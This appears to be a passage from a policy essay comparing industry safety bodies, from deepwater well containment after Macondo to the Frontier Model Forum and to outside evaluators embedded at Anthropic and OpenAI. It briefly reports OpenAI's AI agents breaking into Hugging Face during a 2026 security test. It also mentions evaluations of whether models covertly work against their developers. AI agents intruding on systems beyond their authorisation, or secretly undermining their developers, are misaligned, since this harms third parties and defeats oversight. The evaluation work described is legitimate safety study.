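These times are a great improvement on 2010. Macondo put about 4.1 million barrels into the Gulf over 87 days. At the same average rate, a well capped after four and a half days would release a little over 200,000 barrels, about a twentieth as much. That would still be a very large spill, and a real response would probably take longer, because the simulated wellheads had no oil or gas rushing out of them and no wrecked rig in the way. The drills also tested only the capping stack, so they show little about how well the ships would collect oil from a well that couldn't be shut safely.

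The government has been testing the industry's wider spill preparations less often. GAO's November 2026 report *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that BSEE had met its annual target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Officials' reasons included staff shortages and changed priorities. The regulations on spill response plans still dated from 1997, and an update that would include lessons from Macondo had stalled. Those plans mostly cover oil cleanup, and containment falls under a separate rule, but both depend on the regulator checking that companies are ready.

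### MWCC in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 MWCC had nine members, which accounted for roughly 70 percent of drilling in the deepwater Gulf, according to W-Industries (2025), an engineering contractor. MWCC's founding members had held about the same share. The company had just hired W-Industries to build parts of a new collection system that works from a drillship and can run for up to six months while crews drill relief wells.

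Sources disagree about how many capping stacks MWCC has. An undated BSEE document lists five on the Gulf Coast, three of them available through MWCC, while ExxonMobil's *The energy industry’s joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* attributes all five to MWCC. Most of the system works at pressures up to 15,000 psi, but MWCC has also built a stack for 20,000 psi. Its depth limit is still 10,000 feet.

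So far the Commission's fear of neglect has not come true. MWCC has replaced its interim system, signed a 20-year operating agreement for its two tankers and kept buying equipment. The permit rule probably helped, because a company that wants to drill a higher-pressure well has to show that somebody can cap it. The objection about unusual accidents still stands, since none of these improvements deals with a rig lying on top of the well.

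MWCC does not appear to have used its equipment on a real blowout. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) nevertheless listed the creation of companies that can cap deepwater wells among the strong improvements since Macondo. This seems fair, because the industry had nothing comparable in 2010, but the evidence for the improvement comes from drills.

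### Why pooling equipment was easier

Oil companies may find it easier to share equipment than to police each other. Whether a capping stack holds pressure is much harder to dispute than a judgement about another company's safety culture. MWCC can also charge for access, so companies cannot count on its help without paying. The Center has no similar leverage, because companies that stay out still benefit if its members avoid a disaster.

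Sharing equipment also reveals little about how a company drills, so it mostly avoids the fears about trade secrets that made inspections by rivals unattractive. Those fears can return in an emergency. At Macondo, experts from other companies helped the government oversee BP's work. This raised concerns about confidential information, conflicts of interest and legal liability, and the Commission noted that nobody resolved them.

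The permit requirement does not fully explain why MWCC was founded, because the founders made their commitment before the regulator asked for proof of containment. Deepwater drilling had stopped, though, and they could guess that the government would want something similar before drilling resumed. The requirement better explains why smaller producers signed up so quickly and why the industry has kept paying. Such a requirement also doesn't need equipment to inspect. The government already requires audits of safety management, and it could have made peer inspection a condition of drilling too.

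The Marine Spill Response Corporation fits this explanation less well. It was also a shared body for responding to spills, but spill-response technology barely advanced in two decades. Pooling equipment may be easier to start than peer inspection, but it can still stagnate unless someone keeps demanding improvements.

MWCC's role is also much narrower than the one the Commission wanted for a safety institute. It can limit the oil that escapes after a blowout, but it does not judge how its members drill, and a capping stack could not have saved the 11 people who died at Macondo. After the 2012 drill, Shell executive John Hollowell called the system an important tool but said the company's focus remained on prevention, gCaptain reported.

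Prevention has been more contentious than containment. In *Hearing to receive testimony on the Well Control Rule and other regulations*, Milito (2015) cited the two containment groups and the Center in arguing for API that offshore work was safer than ever. He called much of a proposed federal rule on blowout preventers and well control sensible, but objected to significant parts that he argued could increase risk.

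## The Frontier Model Forum: an AI industry body compared with INPO

INPO, the Center and MWCC were all set up after an accident, but the leading AI companies set up a joint safety body without one. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on the safety of "frontier" models, roughly the most capable AI systems of the day. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page listed all six companies in mid-2025, but in November 2026 its home page listed only the four founders, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta still belong.

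To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It also needs a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release, and must commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

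Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and members' representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page. In a 2024 version of that page, the Forum also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but the 2026 version does not mention it. MWCC likewise does not appear to have set up the advisory board that the Commission proposed for it.

The Forum has 501(c)(6) tax status, which US trade associations use and which permits lobbying. When the Forum began, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) called it a trade organisation that might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says it does not lobby. It publishes comments on government proposals, but US disclosure law generally doesn't count public comments as lobbying, and its members do their own lobbying. If the Forum continues not to lobby, it meets the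 Commission's demand for separation from lobbying better than the Center does.

The Frontier Model Forum identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It concentrates on threats to public safety, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. It has an AI Safety Fund and runs workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of the models themselves and companies' safety frameworks. One of its technical reports describes how developers test models for dangerous capabilities.

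In its public descriptions, the Forum does not mention inspecting, grading or penalising members. The entry criteria come closest, because an applicant must supply evidence of its safety processes. But the Forum describes no later check on whether a member still follows those processes, and no procedure for expelling one that doesn't.

### A closer match for the Center

The Forum has more in common with the Center for Offshore Safety than with INPO.

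| | INPO | The Center | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Companies that do about three-quarters of US offshore work | Four to six large US developers |
| Lobbying | None | Belongs to API, which lobbies | Says it does none |
| Checks on members | Inspects every site, with staff on loan from other utilities | Accredits the firms that audit them | None described |
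| What members learn about each other | Every site's grade | Anonymous accident reports and combined statistics | Safety and security information that companies choose to share |
| Outside pressure | An insurer and the NRC | A federal rule requiring audits | No insurer and no licensing authority |

The Forum is more clearly separate from lobbying than the Center, but it does less to check its members. The Center wrote the protocol for audits that federal law requires, and it publishes yearly figures on its members' accidents. The Forum appears to do neither. Like the Center, it also doesn't cover the whole industry. Its list of members has never included SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

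Like the containment companies, the Forum mostly shares things that reveal little about how a member builds its products, such as research funding and general testing methods, and it avoids judging how well each company uses them.

### Proposals to borrow from nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look to aviation and nuclear power for ways to improve the Forum. They consider industry consortia to have been key to improving safety in both industries. They draw four lessons from each and use them to make five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators. They argue for voluntary bodies because AI companies have much of the expertise and money needed to deal with new risks, and a consortium can use these without burdening firms excessively.

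This argument is reasonable, but both industries it draws on are successes, so it can show what good consortia have in common but not whether disappointing ones had the same features. The oil industry also had expertise and money, yet API took ten years to produce a standard on cementing wells. Even for nuclear power, it is hard to separate INPO's contribution from that of a stricter regulator.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, focuses on the financial pressure insurers can apply. Insurance tends to make companies less careful because someone else pays for the damage, an effect called moral hazard. An insurer can counteract this by inspecting its clients, charging the riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the clients' reduced care causes.

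Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because the market does little to punish that kind of carelessness. He argues that AI developers might take too little care because they are racing for market share, safety research is expensive and also benefits rivals, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An "AI Three Mile Island" would harm the whole industry's reputation, but each company would suffer only part of that damage and so has too little reason to prevent such an accident.

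Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The proposal closely resembles NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual, and nuclear insurance is one of his case studies. He doubts that such an insurer would form unless the law required developers to buy the cover. He would also bar companies from meeting that requirement through an insurer that they own alone. Without this restriction, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have little need of a mutual's approval because, like the biggest oil companies, they could absorb very large losses themselves.

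Setting the premiums would be difficult. NEIL could use INPO's grades, but nobody grades AI developers comparably, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate the risk from. A mutual would probably have to create its own inspectorate before its premiums could reflect risk accurately. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but might well gain from compulsory insurance.

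### How well the nuclear comparison fits

AI is better suited to peer accountability than offshore oil in one way, because it has so few leading developers. INPO's president had to bring together 26 chief executives, while the Forum has far fewer members. An accident at one AI company could also bring restrictions on all of them, as Macondo did for drillers.

Signs of this shared interest appeared in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, during a security test. The incident added to the pressure on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to agree on common standards, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which recounts reporting by the technology publication The Information. But AI companies can also benefit from a rival's setbacks, while nuclear utilities seldom did.

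Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection in AI than in nuclear power or offshore drilling. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic, as INPO's visiting peers inspect other utilities' plants, would see how Anthropic trains its models, which is what OpenAI would most like to know. The oil companies had a similar worry about drilling technology, but an AI developer's advantage depends more on its methods.

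AI changes so quickly that it is hard to write standards for it. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in the two years between INPO's inspections of a plant. The Forum calls its report on testing for dangerous capabilities a snapshot because the science is advancing quickly. This rapid change is a reason to inspect AI companies more often and to avoid relying on a fixed list of requirements.

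An AI version of INPO would have much less legal support than INPO gets from the NRC. Laws in the EU, California and New York identify the most powerful models by the computation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the two states' is 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). These laws impose duties on developers, but none requires a license like a nuclear plant's. At Peach Bottom, INPO could pass its concerns to the NRC, which had the power to shut the plant. If the Forum found a member behaving dangerously, it could not turn to any US agency with equivalent authority over AI developers.

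### A proposed standards authority

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would fill part of this gap by vetting AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. A draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected. Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea, Gold reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action, as 李 recounts.

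*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies now plan to start the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this testing, though some members of the working group doubt that the centre has enough resources.

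Comparing this plan to FINRA is misleading. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. The companies have not said how the new authority would enforce its standards. Without a law behind it, an organisation that writes standards and certifies auditors would look much more like the Center than like FINRA. It would also be weaker than the Center, because a federal rule at least requires oil companies to have the audits.

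The working group does not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some critics worry that the founders could write standards that keep smaller competitors out. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to respond to public fears.

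### Antitrust limits

Competitors that cooperate on safety take a legal risk, because US antitrust law generally forbids them from agreeing to limit what they sell. Both the government and customers can sue over such agreements.

The Forum's current work probably carries little antitrust risk, since sharing methods of testing for dangerous capabilities does not restrict what anyone can buy. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier because it would limit what customers can get. Peer accountability on INPO's model would probably fall between the two, because rival chief executives who pressed a company to fix its safety problems might also be pressing it to hold back a competing product. The Commission never found an answer to this problem for oil, and AI companies have more reason to worry about it because they compete so directly.

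### Outside assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let in outside assessors instead of inspecting each other. This avoids much of the difficulty with trade secrets and antitrust, because the assessor deals with each company separately and doesn't sell a competing model.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. The company can, however, require METR to redact certain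 sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic soon used its power to redact. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

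On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
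| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

The assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only what each evaluation needs. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to redact confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo Research under which a finding can't be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

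Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. His description seems fair, since Goodfire's main audience is the company it examines.

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a harsher critique published before the October announcement, argued that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties, but INPO's inspectors are also close to their industry, and their familiarity with nuclear plants is part of what makes them useful. Gyges's better argument is that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors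 who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that the assessments may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

The assessors do the job of INPO's on-site inspectors, and in some ways do it better. METR's staff can follow a model as Anthropic develops it, whereas INPO's teams only visited plants. METR and Apollo also publish conclusions that INPO would have kept from the public.

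INPO showed its inspection results to every chief executive in the nuclear industry, and the AI arrangements have no equivalent. At Anthropic, the public gets METR's conclusions, but the company withholds much of the evidence so that competitors won't see it. No AI executive has to answer to rivals for a poor result, and insurance premiums don't depend on it.

Companies' results are also hard to compare, because each company chooses its assessors and negotiates its own terms. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, it conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should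 hold no equity in the companies they assess, but a joint investment on that scale could also make it harder for Accenture to be blunt.

METR has come closest to a common inspection. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records few redactions that affected its conclusions, unlike the November assessment of Anthropic alone. The pilot shows that rival developers will submit to the same outside assessor, even Meta, whose chief executive later opposed a standards body. But they took part voluntarily, so any of them could decline the next assessment.
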